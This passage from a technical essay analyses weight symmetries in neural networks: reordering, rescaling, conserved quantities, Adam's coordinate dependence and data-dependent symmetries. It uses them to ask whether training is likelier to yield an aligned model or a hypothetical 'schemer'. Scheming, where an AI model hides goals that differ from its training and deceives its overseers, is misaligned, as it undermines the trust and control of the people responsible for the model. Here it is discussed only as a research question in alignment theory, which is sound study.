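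Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common hidden symmetries are from the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter a network's function. Each hidden neuron has one rescaling that alters nothing, so this number is at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons. Their smallest network had 95 weights and biases and 15 hidden neurons, for a maximum of 80. They drew 5,000 random initializations for each architecture and treated a network that reached the maximum as having no hidden symmetries. Among networks with four layers, 25 percent reached it at width 5, 48 percent at width 10 and 66 percent at width 15. With six layers, the figures were 1, 3 and 5 percent. The networks were untrained and tiny by current standards, and Grigsby and colleagues left the effect of training to future work.

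A ReLU network can have hidden symmetries even when no smaller version of its architecture could compute the same function. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, construct a region of weight settings where this happens. They also prove that nearly every ReLU architecture has a region with no hidden symmetries.

Gaps in the catalog don't affect the question about scheming, because every missing symmetry also leaves behavior unchanged. Nguyen and Montúfar show that, for many common losses, no change of weights can alter behavior while preserving the loss on every possible dataset. Suppose a change moved some output from 1 to 3. Under squared error, both outputs have the same loss if the label is 2, but not if it is 1, and some possible dataset contains that input with the label 1. For these losses, a loss symmetry that changes behavior therefore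 has to depend on the particular training data, as the mirror symmetry of the cat and dog photographs does.

### The same function can train differently

In the previous section, two weight settings for the same function gave different functions after a single training step. To see what happens over a whole run, consider the model f(x) = awx with one training example, x = 1, whose target is 2. The loss is ½(aw − 2)². The starting points (w, a) = (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both give f(x) = x, and they differ by a rescaling with α = 2. If r = aw − 2 is the error, one step of gradient descent gives

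w_new = w − ηra, a_new = a − ηrw.

With η = 0.1, the first step goes as follows.

| Start (w, a) | Product aw | After one step | New product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1 | (2.05, 0.7) | 1.435 |

The second model learns faster because its larger weight, w = 2, multiplies the change in a. For small steps, the product changes at a rate proportional to a² + w², which is 2 for the first model and 4.25 for the second. Some training methods exploit such differences. Zhao and colleagues describe "teleportation", which moves the weights to an equivalent setting with a larger gradient and then continues training.

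Both models in the table eventually reach aw = 2 and so compute the same function again. That need not happen in a larger model. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = awx₁ + cvx₂

and train it only on the input (1, 1), with a target of 4. If all four weights start at 1, the two halves learn at the same speed, and training ends with f = 2x₁ + 2x₂. Now replace (w, a) = (1, 1) with (2, 0.5) before training. The initial function is still x₁ + x₂, but the first half learns faster, and training with very small steps ends at about 2.31x₁ + 1.69x₂. Both trained models give 4 on the training input. On the input (1, 0), which never came up in training, one gives 2 and the other 2.31.

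So a function-preserving symmetry can affect off-distribution behavior indirectly, if someone applies it before further training. The proof in the previous section shows that orthogonal changes, such as reordering neurons or flipping signs, do not have this effect under plain gradient descent. Under Adam, this may not hold for rotations. The proof does not cover rescaling or most of the matrices S and T in attention, because they are not orthogonal.

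### Conserved quantities

In the model f(x) = awx, the gap between the two starting points survives training almost intact. In idealized training, where the steps are infinitely small, the weights change at the rates

dw/dt = −ra, da/dt = −rw.

Therefore

d(a² − w²)/dt = 2a(−rw) − 2w(−ra) = 0,

and a² − w² is a conserved quantity. It is 0 for the start (1, 1), which leads to w = a ≈ 1.41. It is −3.75 for the start (2, 0.5), which leads to w ≈ 2.15 and a ≈ 0.93.

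The symmetry explains why w² − a² is conserved. A slight rescaling moves the weights (w, a) in the direction (w, −a). The loss doesn't change in that direction, so the gradient is perpendicular to it. But w² − a² increases fastest in the direction (w, −a), so moving perpendicular to it leaves w² − a² the same. For a ReLU neuron with many weights, the conserved quantity is the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights minus the sum of the squares of its incoming weights and bias. In a standard attention head, the entries of QᵀQ − KᵀK and VᵀV − OᵀO are conserved.

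Real training takes steps of finite size. As Yang and Ziyin note, each step is still perpendicular to the symmetry direction at the point where it begins. But a straight step leaves the curve on which the quantity is constant. In the example, multiplying out the squares gives

a_new² − w_new² = (a² − w²)(1 − η²r²).

On the first step from (2, 0.5), η²r² = 0.01, so the quantity shrinks by 1 percent, from −3.75 to −3.7125. Later steps shrink it less because the error is smaller, and it shrinks by only about 1.4 percent over the whole run.

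The loss is always pulling toward balance here, in a sense that Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, make precise. To a good approximation, gradient descent with small but finite steps behaves like idealized training on a slightly different loss,

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²,

where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. Both starting points have L = 0.5. The extra term is 0.05 at (1, 1) and about 0.106 at (2, 0.5), so the modified loss no longer has the rescaling symmetry. Orthogonal changes preserve the length of the gradient, and so they remain symmetries.

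Large steps can break the conservation law badly. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, study this same model with an arbitrary target y. When the valley in the loss is too steep for the step size, the weights bounce from one side to the other, and on average the bouncing pushes a² − w² toward zero. Training can settle only where

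|a² − w²| ≤ 2√(1/η² − y²).

With a target of 2 and a step size of 0.1, the limit is about 19.6, so the run from (2, 0.5) is unaffected. With a step size of 0.4, the limit is 3, so the initial value of −3.75 is too large in magnitude to persist. Nguyen and Montúfar trained a language model by SGD with a constant step size and found that the attention quantities could stay roughly constant while the model learned, but some drifted in long runs.

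Nguyen and Montúfar show that every conserved quantity comes from a symmetry, but some continuous symmetries have no conserved quantity of their own, so the analogy with Noether's theorem in physics holds in only one direction. Their example is the linear network f(x) = UVᵀx, where U and V are 2×2 matrices with columns u₁, u₂ and v₁, v₂. Replacing U with US and V with V(S⁻¹)ᵀ leaves f unchanged for any invertible 2×2 matrix S. Since S has four entries, there are four independent symmetries.

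| Symmetry | Conserved quantity |
|---|---|
| Rescale u₁ against v₁ | ‖u₁‖² − ‖v₁‖² |
| Rescale u₂ against v₂ | ‖u₂‖² − ‖v₂‖² |
| Stretch along one diagonal and shrink along the other | u₁·u₂ − v₁·v₂ |
| Rotate | None |

A symmetry gives a conserved quantity in this way only if it moves the weights in the direction in which that quantity rises fastest. A rotation cannot do this, because it eventually brings the weights back to where they started, and a quantity that rose all the way around would have two different values at the same weights. Among the hidden symmetries of ReLU networks, Gegenfurtner and colleagues found that those involving always-active neurons give conserved quantities, at least locally, while some that arise from combining layers do not.

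### Counting the copies

Suppose a layer has h neurons and no two are alike. Its h! orderings are h! different weight settings that compute the same function, whatever that function is. If training shares the reordering symmetry, it is equally likely to end near any of them. Let p(f) be the probability of ending near one particular setting for the function f, and p(g) the same for another function g. Then the odds of f against g are

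h! p(f) / h! p(g) = p(f) / p(g).

A schemer has as many equivalent weight settings as an aligned model with the same architecture, so the enormous number of these settings is no reason to expect one model rather than the other.

Rescaling does not cancel as simply, because it gives each function infinitely many weight settings that are not equally likely. A neuron with w = 2 and a = 3 contributes the same as one with w = 200 and a = 0.03, but an ordinary random initialization is far more likely to produce weights near the first pair.

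Redundant neurons complicate the comparison further. If two of three neurons are identical, there are three distinct orderings instead of six. But identical neurons can also divide their outgoing weight between them in any proportion, so functions with redundant neurons don't necessarily get fewer copies. Their equivalent settings form a continuous set, and we have to compare the sizes of these sets instead of counting settings.

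The two-neuron ReLU network from the first section shows how much this can matter. Its function, 6x for positive inputs and −5x for negative ones, needs one neuron with a positive incoming weight and one with a negative incoming weight. That leaves two free numbers, one rescaling for each neuron. The simpler function 3 ReLU(x) can use two neurons with positive incoming weights and requires only that a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ = 3, which leaves three free numbers. If each incoming weight is equally likely to start out positive or negative, a quarter of initializations have two positive incoming weights, and those networks output exactly zero for every negative input. Every other exact slope for negative inputs has probability zero.

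A spare neuron can also connect reordered copies of a network that would otherwise be separate. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that in a tanh network with no redundant neurons, adding one neuron to each layer connects all the reordered copies. A neuron whose outgoing weight is zero can take on any incoming weights without affecting the output. So we can make it match neuron A, then gradually transfer A's outgoing weight to it without changing the output. A's original position now has zero outgoing weight, so we can move neuron B there in the same way, and then move A into B's old position.

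The factor of h! therefore cancels when we compare an aligned model and a schemer that both use all their neurons. If one of them could do its job with fewer neurons, it would have more freedom in its remaining weights and could occupy a larger share of weight space. But gradient descent does not sample weight settings uniformly, so that share would not be the probability that training ends there.

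## Does the choice of optimizer break these symmetries?

Training preserves a symmetry of the loss only if the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, respects it too. When the loss is symmetric, transforming the weights transforms the gradient to match, and the optimizer must then turn the transformed gradient into a transformed step. Plain gradient descent does this for rotations because it only multiplies the gradient by a number. SGD with momentum does too, because it steps along a weighted sum of past gradients, and rotating every gradient rotates the sum. Adam, the usual choice for language models, does not generally turn a rotated gradient into a rotated step.

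### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It then updates that weight by

θ_new = θ − η m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On the first step, after a correction for the averages having started at zero, m is the gradient and √v is its absolute value. Every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by about η, however steep or shallow the loss is in that direction.

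Adam's step does not rotate with the gradient, because Adam squares each gradient coordinate separately. Suppose a rotation sends the gradient (5, 0) to (3, 4). If we square first, we get (25, 0), which the rotation sends to (15, 20). If we rotate first, the squares are (9, 16). The steps differ too. For the gradient (5, 0), Adam's first step is (−η, 0), which the rotation sends to (−0.6η, −0.8η). For the gradient (3, 4), the first step is (−η, −η).

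Swapping the coordinates causes no such problem, since (3, 4) becomes (4, 3) and the squares (9, 16) become (16, 9). Flipping the sign of a coordinate leaves its square unchanged, so its step changes sign with it, as required. Adam therefore respects *signed permutations*, which are combinations of reorderings and sign flips. These include a quarter turn, which swaps two coordinates and flips one sign, but not an eighth of a turn.

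*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) gives an example where this changes the function after one step. The model computes w = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, and the loss is ½w². Rotating u and v together by an eighth of a turn leaves w unchanged. With η = 0.1, the first step goes as follows.

| Start | w before the step | w after gradient descent | w after Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = v = (1, 0) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
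| u = v = (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

In the first row, only one coordinate of u has a nonzero gradient, so Adam moves only that one. In the second row, Adam moves each coordinate by the full η.

Singh also proves that any optimizer that applies a fixed nonlinear function φ separately to each entry of the gradient has this problem. The proof first shows that φ(0) must be 0 for the optimizer to respect rotations. Rotating (x, 0) by an angle α gives (x cos α, x sin α), so φ must also satisfy φ(x cos α) = φ(x) cos α. Since cos α can be any number from −1 to 1, shrinking the input by any factor must shrink the output by the same factor. The only functions that do this multiply by a constant, which is what gradient descent does.

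### Matching the optimizer, the initialization and the penalty

Training preserves a symmetry only if the rest of the training setup matches the optimizer. Li and colleagues list combinations of optimizers and other training choices that make the training of a fully connected network equivariant under various transformations of its inputs. Besides Adam, their table includes AdaGrad, an older method that also scales each weight's step by its past squared gradients. The last column lists the penalties on large weights that developers can add to the loss without breaking the symmetry.

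| Transformation of the inputs | Optimizer | Initial weights of the first layer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flips | Adam, AdaGrad | Symmetric around zero | Any ℓp norm |
| Reorderings | Adam, AdaGrad | Independent, with the same distribution | Any ℓp norm |
| Rotations and reflections | SGD with momentum | Independent Gaussian, with the same variance | ℓ2 norm |
| Any invertible linear map | Newton's method | All zero | None |

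SGD with momentum also respects sign flips and reorderings, because these are special cases of rotations and reflections. The condition on initial weights applies only to the first layer, because only that layer has to change when the inputs do.

Rotating Gaussian weights leaves their distribution unchanged because it is the same in every direction. Suppose instead that we draw two weights uniformly between −1 and 1. We could draw (1, 1), but rotating it 45° clockwise gives about (1.41, 0), which we could never draw. Swapping the weights or flipping their signs would still leave the distribution unchanged.

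Penalties on the weights can also break rotational symmetry. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the weights, so it is 5 for (5, 0) but 7 for the rotated weights (3, 4). The ℓ2 norm depends only on the vector's length and is 5 for both. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all weights by the same fraction at each step, commutes with rotations, so, as Singh points out, adding it doesn't change which optimizers respect them.

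Newton's method respects even the stretches that gradient descent does not, because it divides the slope of the loss by its curvature. If we measure a weight in units a quarter the size, its value becomes four times as large. The slope becomes a quarter as large and the curvature a sixteenth, so their ratio becomes four times as large, which is the correct step in the new units. Gradient descent's step would instead become a quarter as large. The condition on the initial weights is needed because zero is the only starting point that no stretch moves. But Newton's method requires a curvature for every pair of weights, which is a trillion numbers for a network with a million weights, so it is of little use for large networks.

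The reorderings in the table include some familiar data symmetries, such as mirroring a photograph or giving it a quarter turn, which only move its pixels. So if a fully connected network starts from independent weights with the same distribution, and the training photographs are mirror-symmetric, Adam is still as likely to produce f as its mirrored counterpart f ∘ g. This argument does not apply to a rotation that mixes the values of different pixels.

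### Rotating the parameters of real networks

Two groups tested in 2024 whether Adam's dependence on the choice of coordinates matters in practice. Xie, Mohamadi and Li trained the language model GPT-2 on a rotated version of its loss (*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, 2024). Adam converged much more slowly than it did on the original loss. It was even slower than a variant that uses one common scale for all the weights and is therefore unaffected by rotation.

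Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, tested how rotating different sets of weights affects training with Adam. At each step they rotated the gradient, passed it to Adam, and rotated Adam's update back. A random rotation of all the weights slowed training by 16 percent for GPT-2 and 96 percent for an image transformer, but had little effect on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Rotating only among the weights that lead into the same neuron did not slow training. A rotation computed from the gradients themselves sped up GPT-2's training.

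These experiments mostly measured how quickly the loss fell. Two networks can train equally fast and still learn different functions, so even the rotations that didn't slow training may have changed what the networks learned.

### Which solution does each optimizer find?

Singh tested this on a problem with many perfect solutions. The task was to reconstruct a hidden 40 × 40 matrix from 462 random weighted sums of its 1,600 entries. The hidden matrix had rank 3, meaning it was the sum of three grids, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. The model was a product UVᵀ of two 40 × 40 matrices that started near zero. As in the previous section's linear network, rotating U and V together leaves the product unchanged.

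Infinitely many matrices fit the 462 sums exactly, so which one training finds depends on the path it takes. Singh ran nine optimizers until they fit the sums almost perfectly, then measured each result's distance from the hidden matrix, relative to that matrix's size. An error of 0 means perfect recovery, and a matrix of zeros would score 1. The errors below are averages over three seeds, using the learning rate at which each optimizer best recovered the matrix.

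| Optimizer | How it scales the step | Respects rotations | Recovery error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Same size in every independent direction of the update | Yes | 0.000 |
| Gradient descent | One fixed number | Yes | 0.131 |
| Scalar-Adam | One adaptive number for all weights | Yes | 0.201 |
| Shampoo | Matrices built from past gradients | Yes | 0.286 |
| Lion | Keeps only signs | No | 0.425 |
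| Signum | Keeps only signs | No | 0.445 |
| RMSProp | Separately for each weight | No | 0.527 |
| Adafactor | Approximately as RMSProp, from row and column totals | No | 0.543 |
| Adam | Separately for each weight | No | 0.573 |

The two groups don't overlap, but respecting rotations only partly explains why an optimizer recovers the matrix. Singh built a version of Adam that uses one scale per row of U or V, which restores the rotation symmetry but still lets different rows take steps of different sizes. Its error was 0.461, so restoring the symmetry closed only about 30 percent of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam, and the rest came from the unequal steps. When the weights start near zero, gradient descent fits the strongest patterns in the matrix first, whereas Adam enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients and so fits weak patterns early too.

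There are also exceptions in both directions. On larger matrices and with longer training, signum recovered the hidden matrix almost exactly, and Shampoo with a fixed setting did worse than Adam at four of five sizes. Another optimizer that respects rotations scored 0.61 on the original problem.

Singh tested the symmetry more directly by rotating the starting weights and keeping everything else the same, in twelve versions of the problem. The rotations changed Adam's final matrix by about a third of its size, even though the rotated and original runs both fit the measurements. Signed permutations moved the starting weights just as far but changed the final matrix only by rounding error. With gradient descent and scalar-Adam, neither rotations nor signed permutations made a difference.

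None of this makes one set of coordinates better on average. Singh's initial weights were Gaussian, so a rotated start is just another seed, as likely as the original. Under gradient descent, starts that differ by such a rotation all lead to the same matrix, but under Adam they can lead to different ones.

Unlike the drift in conserved quantities, the difference between Adam and gradient descent does not go away with smaller steps. Singh hid some of the data in four hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light at each pixel, and compared how the optimizers reconstructed the images after fitting the rest. With a learning rate of one millionth, Adam's reconstructions still differed from those of gradient descent by 5 to 18 percent at the same training loss, while Scalar-Adam's differed by less than 0.1 percent.

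### Transformers that start as the same function

The query and key weights of an attention head have the same symmetry, since only their product matters. Singh trained small transformers in pairs called twins. The second twin started as a copy of the first with a random rotation applied to each head's queries and keys, so the two computed the same function to within rounding error. Both twins then trained on the same data with the same optimizer.

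The task was addition modulo 47, which subtracts 47 from any sum of 47 or more, so 40 + 10 gives 3. Under Adam, the twins' outputs on held-out sums differed by about 0.4 percent after a single step. By the end of training, the outputs differed by 77 percent and the query-key products by 56 percent on average. Since a rotation cannot change these products, the twins had learned different attention patterns.

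Chaotic growth of rounding errors could produce such a gap. To check, Singh trained another copy whose weights differed from the original by tiny random amounts. Under Adam, its outputs ended only 0.002 percent away from the original's. Under Muon, the rotated twins ended 85 percent apart, but a copy with tiny random changes ended 87 percent away. Muon respects the rotation in theory, but on this task it amplifies rounding errors so much that the twins separate anyway. Under SGD, the rotated twins ended only 0.002 percent apart.

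The twins trained with Adam differed in accuracy on held-out sums by at most 0.23 percentage points. But they were only about 40 percent accurate, so they could have made different errors on many of the sums. A larger pair, trained to predict text one character at a time, is more informative. Its outputs ended about 36 percent apart, but its losses on held-out text were nearly equal, at 1.579 and 1.585.

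The effect also appears in fine-tuning. LoRA, a common method, keeps the original weights fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to them. B starts at zero, so rotating the coordinates between B and A leaves the initial function unchanged. On text, the twins trained with Adam ended with products BA that differed by 28 percent, again with almost identical held-out losses.

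So a change to the initial weights that leaves every output the same can still alter which function the network learns. The previous section showed this for rescaling under gradient descent. Under Adam, it is also true of rotations. Testing the starting networks on every possible input therefore would not reveal which function each will learn.

### Rotating the data

DePavia and colleagues rotated the data instead of the weights. Their data points form three clusters in a plane, two with one label and one with the other, so the best boundary between the labels is bent. Vasudeva and colleagues had already shown that, on such data, gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while Adam learns a bent one closer to the best.

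DePavia and colleagues then rotated all the points by about 5.6 degrees, which changed only the coordinates of the classification problem. Adam now learned a straight boundary, which was worse than the one gradient descent learned.

They explain this with SignGD, a simplified version of Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. For suitable rotated clusters, the gradients of each neuron's two incoming weights have the same sign throughout training. SignGD therefore moves both weights by the same amount at every step, and the difference between them eventually becomes small relative to their size. The network ends up classifying points by the sign of x₁ + x₂, so its boundary is the line x₁ = −x₂ whatever the angle of the data, while the boundary learned by gradient descent rotates with the data.

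The theorem excludes quarter turns, which are signed permutations. It also requires stronger conditions on the clusters as the angle gets smaller. The 5.6-degree experiment did not meet those conditions, but both Adam and SignGD learned the predicted line.

Adam can preserve these rotation symmetries if its coordinates are derived from the problem. DePavia and colleagues sampled gradients at random weights, found the main directions in which the gradients varied, and ran Adam in coordinates aligned with those directions. Rotating the data rotates the directions too, so the learned boundary rotates with the data. In their experiments this restored the bent boundary, although they also had to raise ε from its usual tiny value to 3.

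### What survives Adam

Adam preserves the symmetry under reordering neurons. Its running averages move with each neuron's weights, so each neuron receives the same updates in its new position. The h! orderings of a layer of h neurons therefore remain equally likely, and the factor of h! still cancels when we compare an aligned model with a schemer. The same reasoning applies to reordering attention heads and flipping the signs of tanh neurons.

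Adam breaks most of the rotational symmetry inside an attention head. In a head of width 2, gradient descent preserves the symmetry under every rotation and reflection of its queries and keys, while Adam preserves it only under the eight signed permutations of the two coordinates.

This also limits which symmetries could swap aligned models with schemers. Such a symmetry would have to commute with the optimizer as well as preserve the loss. A rotation that mixes different weights generally doesn't commute with Adam, even if it preserves the loss exactly.

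## Which preserved symmetries change what the network does?

Training preserves reorderings of neurons and sign flips of tanh neurons, neither of which changes the network's function. Other symmetries depend on the training data, and these can preserve the training loss, commute with the optimizer, and still change the network's answers to new inputs.

### Four definitions

Zhao and colleagues define four kinds of weight symmetry, which differ in what stays the same and for which data.

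| Kind of symmetry | What stays the same | For which data |
|---|---|---|
| Function-preserving | The output | Every possible input |
| Loss (strict sense) | The loss | Every possible example |
| Data-dependent | The output or the loss | Each example in one particular dataset |
| Distribution | The average output or average loss | One particular distribution |

A strict loss symmetry preserves the loss on every possible example, not just the training loss. It can change the network's outputs only in ways the loss ignores. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a linear network whose loss depends only on the inner products between its outputs for pairs of inputs. Suppose two outputs are (3, 4) and (1, 0), so their inner product is 3. Rotating both by a quarter turn gives (−4, 3) and (0, 1), whose inner product is also 3. Squared error with fixed labels does not allow this, as an earlier example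 showed.

Swapping w and b in f(x) = wx + b is a data-dependent symmetry if the dataset's only input is x = 1. The swap leaves f(1) = w + b unchanged, but if w = 2 and b = 1, it changes f(5) from 11 to 7.

A distribution symmetry can change outputs even on the training inputs. Let f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) be equally common. Swapping the weights from (1, 3) to (3, 1) changes the outputs on these inputs from 2 and 6 to 6 and 2, but the average stays 4. The mirror symmetry of the cat and dog photographs is a distribution symmetry of the loss.

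A function-preserving symmetry satisfies all the other definitions, since equal outputs give equal losses. A strict loss symmetry also preserves the loss on any particular dataset and the average loss over any distribution. The reverse implications don't hold, as the examples show. Zhao and colleagues note that networks related by a distribution symmetry should perform similarly on data from that distribution, but may not on other data.

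### A symmetric loss with uneven odds

None of these definitions mentions the optimizer or the initialization, so none guarantees that training is equivariant. Consider a model with one weight and the loss

L(θ) = (θ − 1)² for θ ≥ 0, and (2θ + 1)² for θ < 0.

The loss has two equally deep valleys, at weights of 1 and −0.5. Let g send each positive weight θ to −θ/2 and each negative weight θ to −2θ. Applying g twice returns the original weight. It swaps the two valleys and preserves the loss everywhere. For example, g swaps 2 and −1, which both have a loss of 1.

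If the initial weight is drawn uniformly between −1 and 2 and trained with η = 0.1, runs that start above zero end at 1 and runs that start below zero end at −0.5. The first result is twice as likely as the second because the initialization puts twice as much probability above zero as below it. Gradient descent doesn't respect g either. One step takes 2 to 1.8 and −1 to −0.6, but g sends 1.8 to −0.9, not −0.6.

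Loss symmetries of this sort are easy to invent. Zhao and colleagues' largest group contains every reversible transformation that preserves the loss. For any two networks with equal loss, it includes a transformation that swaps them and leaves all other weight settings unchanged. Such a transformation could swap an aligned model and a schemer, but that wouldn't be evidence of which one training is more likely to produce.

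### An input that training never uses

The simplest preserved symmetry that changes behavior involves an input that is always zero in training. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

with x₂ = 0 in every training example, and draw w₂ from a distribution that is symmetric about zero. Flipping the sign of x₂ changes none of the training inputs, because −0 = 0. The matching change of weights flips the sign of w₂, and it changes none of the training outputs.

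Under the loss ½(f − y)², the gradient for w₂ is (f − y)x₂, which is always zero because x₂ = 0 in training, so w₂ keeps its initial value however long training lasts. Adam doesn't change it either, since its running averages for w₂ stay at zero. The table shows two seeds trained on the single input (1, 0) with the label 2.

| | Initial (w₁, w₂) | Trained (w₁, w₂) | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (1, 5) |
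|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 0.3, 0.8 | 2, 0.8 | 2 | 6 |
| Seed B | 0.3, −0.8 | 2, −0.8 | 2 | −2 |

No test with x₂ = 0 can distinguish these networks, but they respond to x₂ in opposite ways when it is nonzero. Half of all seeds give a positive w₂ and half give a negative one. The loss, the optimizer and the initialization are all symmetric under flipping the sign of w₂, so training preserves this symmetry even though the flip changes the network's function.

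The even split depends on the initialization. Adding 5 to w₂ also leaves every training output unchanged, and training preserves this shift too, since a run that starts with w₂ = 5.8 ends with w₂ = 5.8. But if w₂ comes from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, a value near 5.8 is more than ten million times less likely than a value near 0.8. And if w₂ came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the network from every seed would respond positively to x₂.

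Real datasets contain inputs like this. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, some pixels near the border are black in every image. Black has the value zero, so the weights on these "dead pixels" have no effect during training. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that ordinary training leaves these weights at their initial values unless it includes explicit regularization, a penalty on large weights that drives them toward zero.

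The paper mainly studies Bayesian networks, which average the predictions of many weight settings. The training data carry no information about the weights on dead pixels, so those weights follow the prior distribution. If a noisy test image has bright pixels near the border, these random weights pass the noise on to the rest of the network. A Bayesian network trained on small color photographs beat an ordinarily trained one by over five percentage points on normal test images. On heavily pixelated images, it was right 44 percent of the time, against 69 percent for the ordinary network.

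Izmailov and colleagues trace the problem to linear dependencies among the inputs, of which dead pixels are a special case. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training, so that the "unused input" is their difference, x₁ − x₂. Their weights w₁ and w₂ then have equal gradients, so w₁ − w₂ never changes. If the weights start at (0.7, 0.1) and the network learns to output 2 at (1, 1), they end at (1.3, 0.7). From the swapped start (0.1, 0.7), they end at (0.7, 1.3). The two networks give the same output whenever x₁ = x₂, but at (1, 0) the first outputs 1.3 and the second 0.7.

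### Equally likely can mean equally absent

Weight decay preserves the symmetry but shrinks w₂ toward zero, because w₂ has no gradient to counteract the decay. The table assumes that each step multiplies w₂ by 0.999 and that its initial values come from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1.

| Steps | w₂ starting from 0.8 | w₂ starting from −0.8 | Seeds with w₂ above 0.1 | Seeds with w₂ below −0.1 |
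|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 46% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | −0.29 | 39% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 2% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | −0.005 | almost none | almost none |

Positive and negative responses to x₂ are equally likely throughout training. But after 5,000 steps nearly every network ignores x₂, a third behavior that the sign flip leaves unchanged. The symmetry fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the two opposite responses but puts no lower limit on either. How often a noticeable response occurs depends on the rest of the training setup, such as the strength of the weight decay and the number of steps.

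### Relabeling pixels, tokens and classes

Flipping x₂ left every training input unchanged, but other data symmetries move the inputs while preserving their distribution. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* uses two round clusters of points, centered at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), each with its own label. Swapping the two coordinates moves almost every point, but each cluster keeps its shape and position. The matching weight change swaps the two columns of the first weight matrix. If training shares this symmetry, a network that relies mostly on x₁ is exactly as likely as its counterpart that relies mostly on x₂.

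Relabeling is also possible when the data have no symmetry, but then it relates two training setups instead of two results of the same setup. Suppose we scramble the pixels of every photograph in the same way, in training and in testing. A fully connected network whose first-layer weights start as independent draws from one distribution has no information about which pixels were neighbors, so it is just as likely to reach any given accuracy on the scrambled photographs as on the originals. This does not make f and its scrambled version equally likely results of training on ordinary photographs, because that training data contain almost nothing like the scrambled ones.

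The same holds for the identities of tokens in a language model, as distinct from their positions in a sentence. The input table assigns each token a list of numbers, and before training these lists are normally drawn independently from one distribution. Swapping "left" and "right" throughout the text has the same effect as swapping their rows in the input table and the corresponding parts of the output layer. Adam preserves this symmetry because the swap only reorders weights. So a model trained on the swapped text has the same probability of learning each behavior, except with the two words swapped.

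A single training setup can produce two equally likely results only if the training text uses the two words in the same way. Real words rarely qualify. For example, "right" also means "correct". Two invented words would qualify if they appeared in exactly matching sentences. So would two tokens that never appear in the training text, a case similar to the unused input. If the model has separate input and output tables, the input rows for these two tokens never receive a gradient. They keep their random initial values or shrink under weight decay, so any difference in how the model reacts to the two tokens is equally likely to go in either direction.

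Class labels behave similarly. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* notes that permuting the classes leaves the data distribution unchanged if someone assigns labels uniformly at random, without regard to the inputs. The matching change to the network permutes the output layer's weights. With genuine labels, swapping "cat" and "dog" would mislabel nearly every cat and dog example, so the swap isn't a symmetry of the data.

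*To Augment or Not to Augment?* measures how symmetric real datasets are by training a classifier to distinguish original examples from randomly transformed ones. If the transformation is a symmetry of the data, no classifier can beat 50 percent. On MNIST digits rotated by random quarter turns, the classifier came close to the best possible score, which is 87.5 percent because one turn in four is by zero degrees. On randomly rotated molecules from QM9, a dataset of about 133,000 small molecules, it scored 98.3 percent, even though a molecule's orientation has no chemical meaning. The likely cause is a convention in the software that generated the structures.

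A test on text gave a similar result. It used crystals written out as lists of atoms for training language models. The order of the atoms has no physical meaning, but a small language model still distinguished reordered lists from the originals 95 percent of the time. So text may lack the symmetries of the thing it describes.

### Networks that are symmetric only on average

An ensemble is a group of networks that differ only in their seeds, and its prediction is the average of theirs. In the unused-input example, the values of w₂ average to zero across seeds, so the infinite ensemble computes 2x₁ and ignores x₂, although almost no single network in it does.

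*Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* and *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* prove the general version. If developers augment the data with every transformation in a group and the rest of training shares the symmetry, then the average f̄ over all seeds satisfies

f̄(gx) = g f̄(x)

for every input x, including off-distribution inputs, and at every point in training. Because training keeps the distribution of the weights symmetric, the outputs for gx have the same distribution as the transformed outputs for x, and taking averages gives the equation.

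The intermediate step is stronger than the equation. If a quarter of seeds gave w₂ = −3 and the rest gave w₂ = 1, the average would be zero, but a positive response would be three times as likely as a negative one. Experiments that measure only an ensemble's average therefore do not fully test whether paired behaviors are equally likely, so we have to rely on the proof for that.

*Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* first tests the theorem on networks that predict the energy of a 5 × 5 grid of magnetic spins, each +1 or −1. Turning the grid by 90 degrees does not change its energy. The experiment used ensembles of 100 to 10,000 fully connected networks, trained on all four orientations of each grid. For the off-distribution test, the spins were replaced with random numbers that were typically about 20 in size. Across the four orientations of such a grid, a single network's predictions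 varied by 82 percent of a typical energy. The average prediction of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8 percent.

In another experiment, convolutional networks learned to classify pictures of clothing in 4, 8 or 16 orientations. The test pictures were handwritten digits rather than clothing. The table shows how many orientations of a digit, including upright, the networks on average classified the same way as the upright digit.

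| Method | Out of 4 | Out of 8 | Out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, augmented data | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Ensemble of 100, augmented data | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
| Network with built-in rotation symmetry | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |

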